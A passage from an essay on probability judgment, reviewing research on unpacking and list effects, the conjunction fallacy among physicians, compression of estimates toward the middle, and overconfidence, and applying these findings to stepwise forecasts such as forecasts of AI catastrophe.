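Dasgupta and colleagues told 59 people about one object in a scene, such as a table, and asked how likely the scene was to contain an object starting with a certain letter. For the letter C, the typical list of examples was "chair, computer, curtain" and the atypical one was "cannon, cow, canoe", each followed by "or any other object starting with a C". People gave higher estimates with typical lists, and lower estimates with atypical lists, than when the question gave no examples.

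A second experiment, with 180 people, used the same words in both typical and atypical lists. For example, a crosswalk is typical near a road and atypical near a sink, and the reverse is true of a coffee maker. Lists lowered judgments when they didn't fit the scene, so the words themselves didn't cause the effect. This time, the typical lists didn't raise judgments.

The narrow-reading and sampling accounts make different predictions for typical lists, and the results are inconsistent. The 2001 experiment found no clear rise. Dasgupta and colleagues report that Sloman and colleagues found a rise only for loosely defined categories, and that a single item was responsible. That item was about guns sold at a hardware store and used a staple gun as the example, which many people would not count as a gun until they saw it on the list. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that their own participants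 showed a rise because they had only 20 seconds to answer, which may have been too short for the effect of the starting point to wear off.

The evidence on time is mixed too. When people had 5 seconds to answer, their judgments rose more after typical lists but did not fall more after atypical ones. When they had to remember three digits while answering, the fall was bigger than in the first experiment but the rise wasn't. As expected, the model fitted these answers best with fewer samples: 170 for the hurried answers and 110 for the distracted ones, instead of 230. But the researchers chose those numbers to fit the answers, so this is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

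None of these accounts explains the lottery result well. All the tickets are equally likely to win, so none of them is a weak example. In the version of the sampling model where people tend to think next of something similar, ticket 57 should lead them to numbers below 50 sooner than ticket 70 would, so the varied list should get the lower judgment, but it got the higher one. Hadjichristidis and colleagues had expected varied examples to raise judgments by bringing more of the category to mind. In an experiment with 494 people, those who saw varied examples listed car models or illnesses of slightly more kinds (2.99 on average, against 2.76), but this did not account for the higher probabilities they gave.

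A list may also lower a judgment because it is harder to take in. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which added detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details readily in mind. Redden and Frederick argue that detail makes an event feel less simple, which people take as a sign that it is improbable. On this account, unlike the narrow-reading one, even a list of typical examples could lower a judgment.

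### The unlikelihood effect

In all these experiments, people had to estimate the probabilities themselves. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) gave people the probabilities and found that they still underestimated the total. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes the original thirteen experiments and reports six more. In the best-known scenario, everyone has a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. One group read that all of this risk came from a single type of flea. The other read that it came from seven types, with probabilities such as 8% and 10% that added up to 58%. Everyone then marked on a slider how likely people were to get the infection. On average, the group that read about seven types gave the lower answer, which Karmarkar and Kupor called the unlikelihood effect.

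They proposed that each small number makes people think the infection is unlikely. Ingendahl and colleagues looked at the individual answers and found that, in most of the original experiments, the majority of people who saw several probabilities answered close to the correct total, while a small group gave very low answers and pulled the average down.

Ingendahl and colleagues then repeated the flea experiment and asked people how they had reached their answers. Some had averaged the seven probabilities, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. Others had used their own knowledge, such as that some infections go unreported. Of those who saw seven fleas, 61% mentioned the 58% figure in their explanation, compared with 84% of those who saw one. The number of fleas made no detectable difference to the answers of people who mentioned the figure, but it made a large difference, of 1.17 standard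 deviations, among those who didn't.

People might have made up these explanations afterwards, so the researchers also tried to prevent the mistake. Without help, the effect was 0.70 standard deviations. A pie chart of the probabilities reduced it to 0.23, and the effect disappeared when people first worked out what share of a town owned a car by adding the shares for each make.

Helping people add the probabilities was less effective in other scenarios. One group read that a lack of vitamin B12 harms the immune system in 96% of people by affecting one protein, and another read about 21 proteins with probabilities of 2% to 8% each. The second group wasn't shown the total, and only eight of its 188 members gave it correctly when asked. A pie chart reduced the unlikelihood effect from 1.39 standard deviations to 0.87. Even when the scenario had just two kinds of pollen, which caused an allergic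 inflammation in 46% and 40% of people, a practice sum reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Faulty arithmetic therefore explains much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

### Lists in forecasts

Listing routes to an event can therefore raise or lower a forecaster's judgment of how likely it is. If the homeowner asks herself how likely her kitchen is to be late because of "a port strike, a burst water main or anything else", she may give a lower figure than if she had asked only how likely it is to be late. Naming late cabinets and a busy fitter might raise the figure or leave it unchanged. Similarly, an argument that illustrates AI catastrophe with one exotic weapon after another may make catastrophe as a whole seem less likely to a reader, even though each example does add to the case.

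Psychologists have found that people judge a possibility to be more likely when they see implausible alternatives to it. A list of improbable ways for humanity to survive could therefore make catastrophe seem more likely. The length of the list may also matter. In *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012) found that consumers who imagined reasons why a product might fail thought failure more likely than those who imagined none, but that beyond a certain point, imagining more reasons lowered their estimates.

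These effects all apply when the forecaster judges the whole event directly. If she instead gives each route its own probability and adds them up, far-fetched routes can push the total too high, as in the earlier example of twenty 1% routes to disaster judged at 3% each. The same list can therefore lower her direct estimate and raise her sum. Even if she gives each of those routes its correct 1%, some readers may average the figures and think the chance of disaster is 1% instead of 20%. Printing the total next to the list would help, though some of the people who saw seven fleas were also shown the total and still answered far too low.

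## Physicians' two-step predictions: sequences overestimated as wholes

Physicians often have to judge the likelihood of events that need several things to go right, unlike the people in most of the experiments on lists. In *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) tested how well physicians do this. The idea came from a case in which a family received misguided advice about probabilities and lost a child to injuries from a prolonged labour.

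In the first survey, 67 obstetricians read about a 29-year-old woman in labour with her first child. The baby was coming brow first. The obstetricians estimated the probability that the baby would turn so that the back of its head faced the mother's back, and that she would then deliver vaginally. On the next screen, they estimated the probability that the baby would turn this way. On the last screen, they learned that it had turned and estimated the probability of a vaginal delivery from there. Because the last question assumes that the baby has turned, multiplying the last two answers gives a stepwise estimate of the probability that both events would happen.

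In the second survey, 84 lung specialists read about a 78-year-old smoker with a nodule in her lung. They estimated the probability that she both had cancer and would have it revealed by a needle biopsy, then judged the two parts separately. The third survey gave the birth scenario to 64 other obstetricians, with the questions in a different order.

| Survey | Physicians | Rated the whole at least as likely as one of its steps | Average direct estimate minus product |
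|---|---|---|---|
| Birth, whole judged first | 67 | 74.6% | 12.8 points |
| Lung nodule, whole judged first | 84 | 86.9% | 19.8 points |
| Birth, steps judged first | 64 | 70.3% | 18.0 points |

A sequence cannot be more likely than its least likely step, and rating it higher is called the conjunction fallacy. The researchers counted 168 of the 215 physicians (78.1%) as making this mistake, including those who rated the sequence equal to its less likely step. For example, they counted a physician who gave the steps 80% and 60% and the sequence 60%, because the more likely step could still fail. Twenty-six physicians rated the sequence higher than both steps.

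The count leaves out some large errors. A doctor who gives each of two steps a 70% chance and the whole sequence 69% has not committed the fallacy, even though the product is 49%. The homeowner with the unfinished kitchen did not commit the fallacy either. Her direct estimate of 60% is lower than her figure for any single step, but it is 18 points above the product of 42%, which equals the average gap in the third survey.

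Such gaps can change which treatment a doctor chooses. Obstetricians may choose an immediate caesarean when the chance of a successful vaginal delivery falls below some threshold. Suppose a doctor's threshold is 50% and she estimates the probabilities of the two steps at 60% and 70%. Their product is 42%, so she would operate, but if her direct estimate of the whole sequence were 15 points higher, at 57%, she would wait.

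The third survey was meant to correct the fallacy by having the obstetricians judge the two steps first, so that they would have both numbers in mind when they judged the whole. The share who committed the fallacy did not change significantly (70.3% instead of 74.6%, P = 0.72), and the average gap was wider than in the first survey. Many of the step estimates were round numbers that are easy to multiply, but only one physician in all three surveys gave a figure for the whole that exactly equalled the product. Arkes and colleagues conclude that the physicians either did not know the multiplication rule or did not see that it applied. Physicians with more years in the profession did no better.

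Nobody knows the true probabilities in these scenarios, so the surveys show that the physicians' estimates were incoherent but not which ones were wrong. In the first survey, estimates of the chance that the baby would turn ranged from 2% to 93%, so many of the doctors must have been far off, but the range doesn't show whether the average was too high or too low.

The wording may also explain part of the gap for the births. In their questionnaire, Arkes and colleagues described the whole as whether the patient would "deliver vaginally", but the last step as a "spontaneous" vaginal delivery. Doctors normally use "spontaneous" for a birth without forceps or suction, so the whole may have included some births that the last step left out. The lung survey did not have this problem, and its gap was the largest of the three.

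### Spinners, landfills and marbles

Older experiments used events with known probabilities, so researchers could compare direct estimates with the right answer. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices implied that people judge the probability of a series to be too close to the probability of its components. This makes them overestimate the chance that all the events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

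Seven years after the fault-tree experiment with cars, Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people sets of three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. The average answers for sets of three identical spinners were:

- three spinners at 50%: 34% (correct answer 12.5%)
- three spinners at 25%: 13% (correct answer 1.6%)
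- three spinners at 12.5%: 8% (correct answer 0.2%)

The error in percentage points is largest for the first set, but the last answer is about forty times too high. Each person judged twelve sets, and 163 of the 210 participants rated at least one set as more likely than its least likely spinner. Participants who saw plain percentages instead of spinners did no better, and describing the spinners as a lottery with a $100 prize didn't help either.

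Fischhoff also ran the task in reverse, asking people to colour three blank spinners so that a player would have a 25% chance of winning. They coloured about 40% of each spinner black, which gives a chance of about 6%. A 25% chance requires colouring about 63% of each spinner black.

One version is structured much like a risk forecast. Fischhoff told 115 people that a landfill could harm someone only if it leaked chemicals, the person came into contact with them, and the contact caused illness. A spinner showed the probability of each step. When the correct probabilities of harm were 12.5%, 1.6% and 0.2%, the average estimates were 30%, 14% and 8%. It made no difference whether the person at risk was the participant or a stranger. Arkes and colleagues knew of no earlier study testing the conjunction fallacy with a sequence of steps, but Fischhoff's landfill study seems to be one.

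About half of the landfill group rarely or never rated the whole sequence above its least likely step. Their estimates averaged 14%, 3.3% and 1.4%. Following the conjunction rule removed most of the error for the most likely sequence, but their average for the least likely one was still seven times too high.

People still overestimate sequences after more experience with the steps. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students watch a computer draw 40 marbles from each of five boxes. The students then judged the probability of drawing a certain kind of marble from one box, or certain kinds from two boxes at once. They then watched another 40 draws from each box and judged again.

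With the extra experience, the correlation between their estimates for pairs of draws and the correct answers rose from 0.41 to 0.62, so they became better at ranking the pairs from least to most likely. But their estimates for pairs were on average 18 points too high in the first round and 17 in the second. Their estimates for single draws were only 3 or 4 points too high.

In a second experiment, 41 students judged pairs of draws, and half of them could see their own estimates for single draws on the screen. These students overestimated pairs by an average of 8 points, compared with 20 points for those who had to remember their estimates. Showing the estimates helped, while asking the obstetricians to judge the steps first did not, possibly because the students could look at the numbers they needed to combine. However, the two studies also differed in many other ways.

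The aid didn't help everyone. By the last round, eight of the twenty students who had it committed the conjunction fallacy on fewer than 10% of the pairs, while six committed it on more than 90%. Those six also gave the most consistent answers from one round to the next, so their errors were not random, and they seem to have been following an incorrect rule.

*The Conjunction Effect* reports that the mistake also persisted when people received feedback and an incentive to answer correctly. The same participants did judge combinations of three statements less likely than combinations of two. People seem to understand that each added condition makes an event less likely, but they don't lower their estimates enough.

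### Why the whole comes out too high

Suppose a sequence has two steps. The first has a 50% chance of succeeding, and if it does, the second has an 80% chance. The chance that both succeed is 0.50 × 0.80, or 40%.

People may average the two numbers instead of multiplying them. Nilsson and colleagues tested a version in which the lower probability gets more weight:

judged probability = 0.8 × lower + 0.2 × higher

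For this sequence, the rule gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%, or 56%. The result can never fall below the probability of the least likely step, so the rule produces the conjunction fallacy whenever the steps differ in probability. It also ranks sequences fairly well, which would explain how the students' correlations could improve while their overestimation stayed the same. The rule predicted answers better than multiplication did for 18 of the 21 students who had to remember their estimates for single draws, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates.

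Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because an average never exceeds the higher of the two numbers, and 26 physicians rated the sequence as more probable than either of its steps. Averaging also ignores how the events are related. Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked students which of two statements about a man chosen at random from a health survey was more probable, and 58% chose "has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55" over "has had one or more heart attacks". When the combination described one man's heart attacks and a different man's age, only 29% chose it. The probability of each event was the same in both versions, so a rule that uses only those two numbers would predict no difference.

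Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which a judge starts from one number and adjusts it too little. If she starts from the first step, at 50%, and goes only halfway to the correct answer of 40%, she says 45%. If the 80% step had come first, she would have said 60%. People seem to expect others to anchor. When Fischhoff asked his lottery designers to make the game look more attractive without changing the chance of winning, they gave the first spinner a larger black sector than the other two.

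That is evidence about what people expect of others, and Fischhoff's main experiment cannot show whether those expectations are correct. Whenever the spinners in a set differed, the least likely one came first, so starting from the first spinner would produce the same estimate as starting from the least likely one. People who mostly respected the conjunction rule did give lower estimates for sets with one very unlikely spinner than for sets of three equal spinners, although the correct answers were the same.

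Finally, a vivid causal story can make an outcome easier to believe. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of very high answers. Students likewise gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than to a deadly flood somewhere in North America.

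Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and then anchor on this higher number. In the two-step example, the judge would start from 80%. If she again adjusted only halfway to 40%, she would say 60%.

People make the error even with spinners and marbles, which involve no story, so stories can't be necessary for it. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) note that the conjunction fallacy is about equally common whether or not people can judge by resemblance, such as how well a description fits a stereotype. They attribute the fallacy to a tendency to add weighted probabilities instead of multiplying them.

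In *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) found that adults who committed the fallacy more often in games with poker chips also did so more often when judging people from descriptions. Having them think aloud reduced their errors about people but not about chips. These results suggest that the two kinds of error share some but not all of their causes.

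Several mechanisms probably produce the overestimation, depending on the person and the task. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones. People seemed to use different strategies in these situations, but every strategy led to overestimation.

### A direct estimate above the product

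All three mechanisms raise the direct estimate but don't change the product of the step estimates. If a forecaster gives two steps probabilities of 50% and 80% and the whole sequence 56%, the product of 40% may still be exactly right. A direct estimate above the product doesn't show that the product is too low, because direct estimates of conjunctions tend to be too high.

The homeowner's feeling that 60% is about right is therefore weaker evidence that her stepwise estimate of 42% is far too pessimistic, or that she was too hard on the cabinets or the fitter. Someone who combines the steps badly would probably feel the same way even if her three step estimates were perfect. But those estimates may still be too low, so 42% isn't necessarily right either.

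The evidence also applies better to direct estimates when the question lays out the steps. The physicians' question about the whole named both steps, and Fischhoff's participants could see all three spinners. The homeowner's friend asked only whether the kitchen would be ready by Christmas. In Istanbul, the forecasters who judged the outcome without a cause gave the lower estimate. Someone who judges a bare outcome may never consider the steps, so there is less reason to expect her to average them, and she has no story to make the outcome seem more likely. She may instead draw on how similar projects have turned out. A direct estimate is most suspect when the question spells out the sequence, although naming the points of failure could lower the estimate by unpacking the complement.

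For a disjunction, the direct estimate falls below the calculated one instead of above it. Fischhoff asked people to imagine spinning twelve spinners at once and to judge the chance that at least one arrow would stop in the black. They said 67% on average, but their estimates for the separate spinners implied 99.6%. So when an event can happen in many ways, a direct estimate below the calculated figure is weak evidence that the calculation is too high.

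### When splitting improves accuracy

In a stepwise estimate, the judge estimates only the individual steps, and a calculator combines them. This removes the errors of averaging and anchoring. Whether the result is more accurate depends on how good the step estimates are.

Fischhoff's participants judged single spinners accurately, putting a 50% spinner at about 49% and a 25% spinner at about 24%. Multiplying three estimates of 49% gives 12%, close to the correct 12.5%, whereas people who estimated the three-spinner sequence directly said 34%. Multiplying three estimates of 24% gives 1.4%, close to the correct 1.6%, whereas the direct estimate was 13%.

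The results of the marble experiment are more mixed. The students who had to remember their estimates put the chance of drawing a coloured marble at 62% for a box where it was 65%, and at 78% for a box where it was 85%. The product of these averages is 48%, 7 points below the correct 55%. For boxes at 25% and 40% they said 34% and 44%, and the product is 15% instead of 10%. These errors of 7 and 5 points are smaller than the average error in this group's direct estimates, which were 20 points too high. One product is too low and the other too high because the students underestimated the likely draws and overestimated the unlikely ones.

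These conditions favored splitting because the participants could see the spinners or had just watched a hundred draws from each box. A forecaster has no such sample for an event that has never happened, so her estimates of the steps may be much worse than theirs.

Splitting also helped in a test with harder questions. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, a 1996 paper by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. The students gave some probabilities directly. For other estimates, they gave probabilities that depended on a related event, and the researchers combined these. The paper reports that the combined estimates were more accurate and changed less when the students answered the questionnaire again.

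This method usually has a different structure from a chain, however. It covers the case in which the related event happens and the case in which it doesn't:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

The homeowner's overall figure of 60% for her fitter came from this formula, which takes a weighted average of her two conditional estimates. If she had put both estimates a tenth lower, at 63% and 18% instead of 70% and 20%, the total would also have been a tenth lower, at 54%. An error that changes both estimates by the same proportion therefore does not grow in the total, but it does grow in a chain.

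Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer's *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988) examines random error, the part of a judgment that would change if the person judged again. Their model derives the random error of a combined estimate from the properties of its components and compares it with the error of a direct estimate. Splitting a judgment can increase or reduce random error, depending on the components.

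A standard approximation shows how this works for a product of two steps. If the true probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the typical errors in judging them are σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between those errors is ρ, then

(typical error of the product)² ≈ p₂²σ₁² + p₁²σ₂² + 2ρp₁p₂σ₁σ₂

Suppose each step has a true probability of 50% and a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the product has a typical error of about 7 points, less than the error in either step, because each step's error is multiplied by the other step's probability. If a direct estimate of the whole also had a random error of 10 points, splitting the estimate into steps would reduce the error. If the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the product has a typical error of 10 points and splitting has no such advantage.

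The error of 7 percentage points is more than a quarter of the correct product, 25%, while the proportional error in each step was only a fifth. For small probabilities, where the difference between 1% and 3% may matter a great deal, proportional error is a more useful measure than error in points.

Longer chains make the difference between separate and shared errors much larger. Take six steps that each have a true probability of 80%, so that the correct product is 26%:

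- If three estimates are a tenth too low (72%) and three are a tenth too high (88%), the product is 25%.
- If all six are a tenth too low, the product is 14%.
- If all six are a tenth too high, the product is 46%.

The errors nearly cancel in the first case but compound in the others. If every estimate is r times the true probability, the product of n estimates is rⁿ times the correct product. When r is 0.9, the product is 81% of the correct value for two steps, 53% for six and 35% for ten.

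The homeowner's estimates may share an error because she is pessimistic about building work in general and rates every stage too low. She may also be wrong about one fact that affects all the stages, such as whether the firm that makes the cabinets and employs the fitter is short of money. Averaging the answers of ten friends would reduce random error, but it would not remove an error that all ten took from the same misleading review of the firm. It also would not remove the effect of a habit that most people share, such as reluctance to give any step more than 80%.

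Splitting thus replaces one source of error with another, and whether this improves the estimate depends partly on the number of steps. Fischhoff's participants directly estimated the chance of success on all three 50% spinners at 2.7 times its true value. Multiplying separate estimates would give an answer too low by the same factor if the judge put each 50% step at 36%, which is a large mistake. With six 80% steps, putting each at 68% would be enough.

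## Uncertain judges: step estimates pulled toward the middle

A judge may give 68% to a step that is really 80% likely because she is unsure how to turn what she knows into a number and chooses one closer to the middle, even if she believes nothing false about the step. Enke and Graeber (2023) measured this kind of doubt in *Cognitive Uncertainty* and found that the more of it people reported, the further their answers were from 0 and 100%.

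In the main experiment on beliefs, 500 online participants saw two bags of 100 balls each. For example, bag A held 75 red balls and 25 blue ones, and bag B held the reverse. A computer chose one bag and showed participants a few balls drawn from it, and they estimated the percentage chance that it had chosen bag A. They knew what was in both bags and how likely the computer was to choose each, so every problem had a correct answer. If the odds of bag A start at 9 to 1 and the computer draws one red ball, which is three times as likely to come from bag A, the odds rise to 27 to 1, or a 96% chance. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning $10.

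Participants then said how certain they were that the best possible guess lay within one percentage point of their own. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus this certainty, so a person who is 70% certain has 30% cognitive uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about the bag, since someone can be quite sure that the right answer is 50%. Participants reported some cognitive uncertainty for 93% of their answers.

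Enke and Graeber fitted a straight-line model to the answers, which implies these averages:

| Correct answer | Average answer at no cognitive uncertainty | Average answer at 50% cognitive uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 28% |
| 95% | 87% | 73% |

When the correct answer rose by 1 in log odds, the judged answer rose by 0.55 among people who reported no cognitive uncertainty and by 0.34 among people who reported 50% uncertainty. So even people who claimed full certainty gave compressed answers on average. But the median answers of the more certain half were fairly close to correct, so a minority of very inaccurate answers probably accounts for part of the compression.

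To test whether difficulty causes compression, Enke and Graeber had some participants solve the same problems with the numbers written as expressions like (7×6/2 − 11)%, which equals 10%. This raised cognitive uncertainty about the bags by 48% and moved the answers closer to the middle. The correct answers hadn't changed, so a fixed personal dislike of extreme numbers can't explain the shift.

Forecasts showed the same pattern. The researchers asked 1,000 people how likely it was that $100 invested in large American companies would be worth less than a given amount a year later. Compared with how often such returns had occurred between 1980 and 2018, people overestimated unlikely results and underestimated likely ones, and those who were less certain did so more. Historical frequencies are only a rough standard, because the coming year may differ from the past.

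Cognitive uncertainty only weakly predicted how wrong any one answer was in the bag problems, where its correlation with the distance from the correct answer was 0.17. The participants were members of the public solving unfamiliar puzzles, and specialists may compress their estimates less on questions in their own field. On the other hand, compression may be stronger for questions about the future because, unlike bag problems, they don't supply all the information needed to answer them.

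### The middle is not always 50%

Enke and Graeber describe each answer as a mixture of a person's own calculation and a default, the answer she would give without thinking:

answer = λ × calculation + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and it falls as the problem gets harder. If λ is 0.8, a person who calculates 95% and has a default of 50% will answer 86%. The equation also fits people who sometimes answer at random, and the default is then their average random answer.

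For the bag problems, Enke and Graeber estimated the default at 52%. In April 2011, intelligence officers told President Obama that the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound in Pakistan was 30% to 95%. Obama replied that it was a coin flip. In *Cognitive uncertainty*, a VoxEU column, Enke and Graeber interpret his reply as a way of saying "I don't know".

The wording of a question can change the default estimate. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people how likely it was that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week". This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, and splitting the probability equally between them gives 50%. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. This wording suggests seven possibilities, one for each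 day, and an equal split gives 14%. Although both questions describe the same event, judgments shifted toward 50% with the first wording and toward 14% with the second.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans and found weaker effects. The median answer about Sunday was 24% with the two-way wording and 15% with the seven-way wording. When the question was whether the warmest day would be a weekday, the seven-way wording raised the median from 60% to 71%, which matches equal shares among the days (five out of seven). A question about a job applicant showed that the effect doesn't require complete ignorance. Participants knew that ten of 100 applicants would get an offer and had read part of her recommendation letter, but the median was 70% with one wording and 50% with the other.

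Wording did not detectably change judgments about which of thirty companies' shares would rise most, or choices between $10 for certain and a bet on one of those companies. Enke and Graeber also got mixed results when they raised the number of possibilities in their own problems from two to ten. The number of options can evidently shift the value that estimates are pulled toward, but it does not do so reliably.

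The questions in a stepwise estimate are mostly yes-or-no, so doubt may pull the answers toward 50%. But if a friend asks the homeowner which of four weeks the fitter will start in, an equal split gives each week 25%, and doubt may pull her estimate for the promised week toward 25% instead.

### Random error and hedging

Compression can also arise without any default. If the evidence supports 98%, an estimate can be at most two points too high but up to 98 points too low. Random errors near 100% therefore lower the average estimate.

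Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, turn this into a formula. In their model, a person judges an event's probability by recalling a sample of past cases and counting those in which the event happened. With some probability d, below one half, she misreads a case, counting a success as a failure or the reverse. If the true probability is P, her average estimate is

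(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

Suppose the homeowner recalls 100 deliveries, of which 95 came on time, and misreads one case in ten. On average, she correctly counts 85.5 of the on-time deliveries and miscounts 0.5 late deliveries as on time, so she estimates 86% instead of 95%. With the same error rate, her average estimate would be 14% for an event with a true probability of 5%, and would remain accurate for an event with a probability of 50%.

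These errors don't cancel in a chain. Errors of a tenth in each direction nearly cancelled in the earlier example of six 80% steps, but no estimate of a 95% step can be a tenth too high. If the homeowner judges six 95% steps in this way and her errors are unrelated, her product will average 0.86 to the power of 6, or 40%, instead of the correct 74%.

The formula also offers a rival explanation of subadditivity. It adds d to the estimate for each separately judged part, so the judged probabilities of n parts add up to (1 − 2d) × P + nd, which exceeds the judged probability of the whole by (n − 1) × d. In the causes-of-death experiment, the judged probabilities of three parts added up to 15 points more than that of the whole, which would require an error rate d of 7.5%. Under the formula, the judged probabilities of an event and its complement still add up to 100%.

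Random error can't be the only cause of people's mistakes about probability. The original model allows the conjunction fallacy in at most half of all judgments, but 78% of the physicians committed it. Costello and Watts had to extend the model to account for rates that high.

People may also choose a middling number on purpose, as Yudkowsky suspected, and there is evidence of similar behaviour in language models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a language model research a question separately and another reconciles their forecasts. One question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. The model calculated that a record that had stood for 14 years had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but it lowered its forecast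 from 98% to 97% to cover small risks it might have missed.

Alur and colleagues think this hedging probably comes from training on people's ratings of the model's answers. That example is ambiguous, since the Paris Olympics were about to begin and records are more likely to be broken there. Another of their examples is even weaker. The model gave a bond index a 60% chance of rising over a month, and the index did rise, but it had risen in about 61% of past months.

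Ordinary scoring does little to discourage hedging. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, hedging adds (q − p)² to her expected score. Saying 85% when the true probability is 95% adds only 0.01, and saying 1.6% when it is 0.1% adds about 0.0002. A forecaster can have an excellent record on single questions while hedging enough to make the product of many step estimates badly wrong.

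### People who are too sure

Other evidence suggests the opposite problem, overconfidence. According to the encyclopedia entry *Overconfidence effect*, people who said they were 100% certain of their answers to true-or-false questions were wrong 20% of the time, and people who claimed to be certain in a spelling task were wrong about as often. The entry adds that confidence exceeds accuracy mainly on hard questions about unfamiliar topics. Most steps in a forecast about new technology raise questions of this kind.

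Plous's textbook chapter on judgment, *Overconfidence*, gives two examples from engineering. Two months before the Chernobyl accident, a Ukrainian minister put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the space shuttle Challenger exploded on the twenty-fifth mission. At that rate, the chance of any such failure in 25 launches would have been one in 4,000. Plous picked cases that ended in disaster, though, so they don't show how often such confident claims are wrong.

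*The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, from overestimating one's own performance and ranking oneself too high among others. Overprecision appears to be the most persistent of the three.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that the same answers can look underconfident in one analysis and overconfident in another, which could explain why these findings seem to contradict the bag experiments. Researchers who find underconfidence usually start from the true probability and look at what people say about it, while those who find overconfidence start from what people say and check how often they are right. Random error in the answers can produce both results.

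For example, a forecaster judges 100 events that each have a 90% chance of happening and 100 that each have a 10% chance. She always answers either 90% or 10%, and she confuses the two kinds in a fifth of cases.

- For the events with a true chance of 90%, she says 90% eighty times and 10% twenty times. Her average answer is 74%, so she looks underconfident.
- Of the 100 events to which she gives 90%, eighty really have that chance and twenty have a 10% chance. About 74 of them happen, so she looks overconfident.

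Suppose she judges a chain of six steps that are each really 90% likely. If her errors are unrelated, the product of her estimates will average 16%, when it should be 53%. But if she reports 90% for each of six steps, the product is 53%, and a reader who knows her record should put the chain's probability at about 16%. So people can underestimate chains of likely steps and still overestimate the chains they call likely.

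Random error may not explain all overconfidence. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) is a critique of Erev and colleagues, published in the same journal as their paper. Researchers can estimate the amount of error by asking people the same question twice. Enke and Graeber did this with some of their problems, and people's answers tended to change more when they had reported more cognitive uncertainty.

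### A model of compression

To see what compression does to a product, it helps to leave out random error and assume that a judge shrinks every probability by the same rule:

judged log odds = compression factor × true log odds

A factor of 1 leaves probabilities unchanged, and a factor of 0 turns them all into 50%. A step with a 95% probability has odds of 19 and log odds of 2.94. With a factor of 0.6, the judged log odds are 1.77, which correspond to odds of 5.85 and a probability of 85.4%. The rule treats an event and its complement alike, so 5% becomes 14.6% and the two judged probabilities still add up to 100%.

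The 0.6 is illustrative. It is close to the 0.55 that Enke and Graeber found among their most certain participants. In Costello and Watts's model, an error rate of 10% has nearly the same effect as a factor of 0.6 on steps at 95% and 5%. But nobody has measured the factor for experts judging the steps of an AI catastrophe.

The table shows the factor applied to three conjunctions and one disjunction. For comparison, the last column shows the result if a judge shrinks the probability of the whole event by the same factor, without splitting the event into steps.

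| Event | True probability | Stepwise estimate | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 95% each | 73.5% | 38.8% | 64.8% |
| Six steps at 5% each | 0.0000016% | 0.00097% | 0.0021% |
| Five steps at 95% and one at 5% | 3.9% | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| At least one of ten independent routes at 0.1% each | 1.0% | 14.6% | 6.0% |

Compression nearly halves the product for six likely steps. For six unlikely steps, it makes the product about 620 times too high, though still tiny. Even with a milder factor of 0.8, each 95% step becomes 91.3% and the product is 58.1%, about 15 percentage points lower than without compression.

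The mixed chain is more like a real forecast, in which most steps look probable and one looks doubtful. Compression lowers the estimates for the five likely steps to 85.4% each, which on its own would reduce the product by about 41%. But it also nearly triples the estimate for the doubtful step, so the product ends up too high.

In the last row, the judge estimates each 0.1% route at about 1.6%, which makes disaster seem fifteen times too likely. Survival is a conjunction of ten steps, each with a 99.9% chance of escaping one route, so the same compression lowers its estimated probability from 99% to 85.4%. Similarly, the judge in the first row overestimates the chance of at least one failure, at 61.2% instead of 26.5%.

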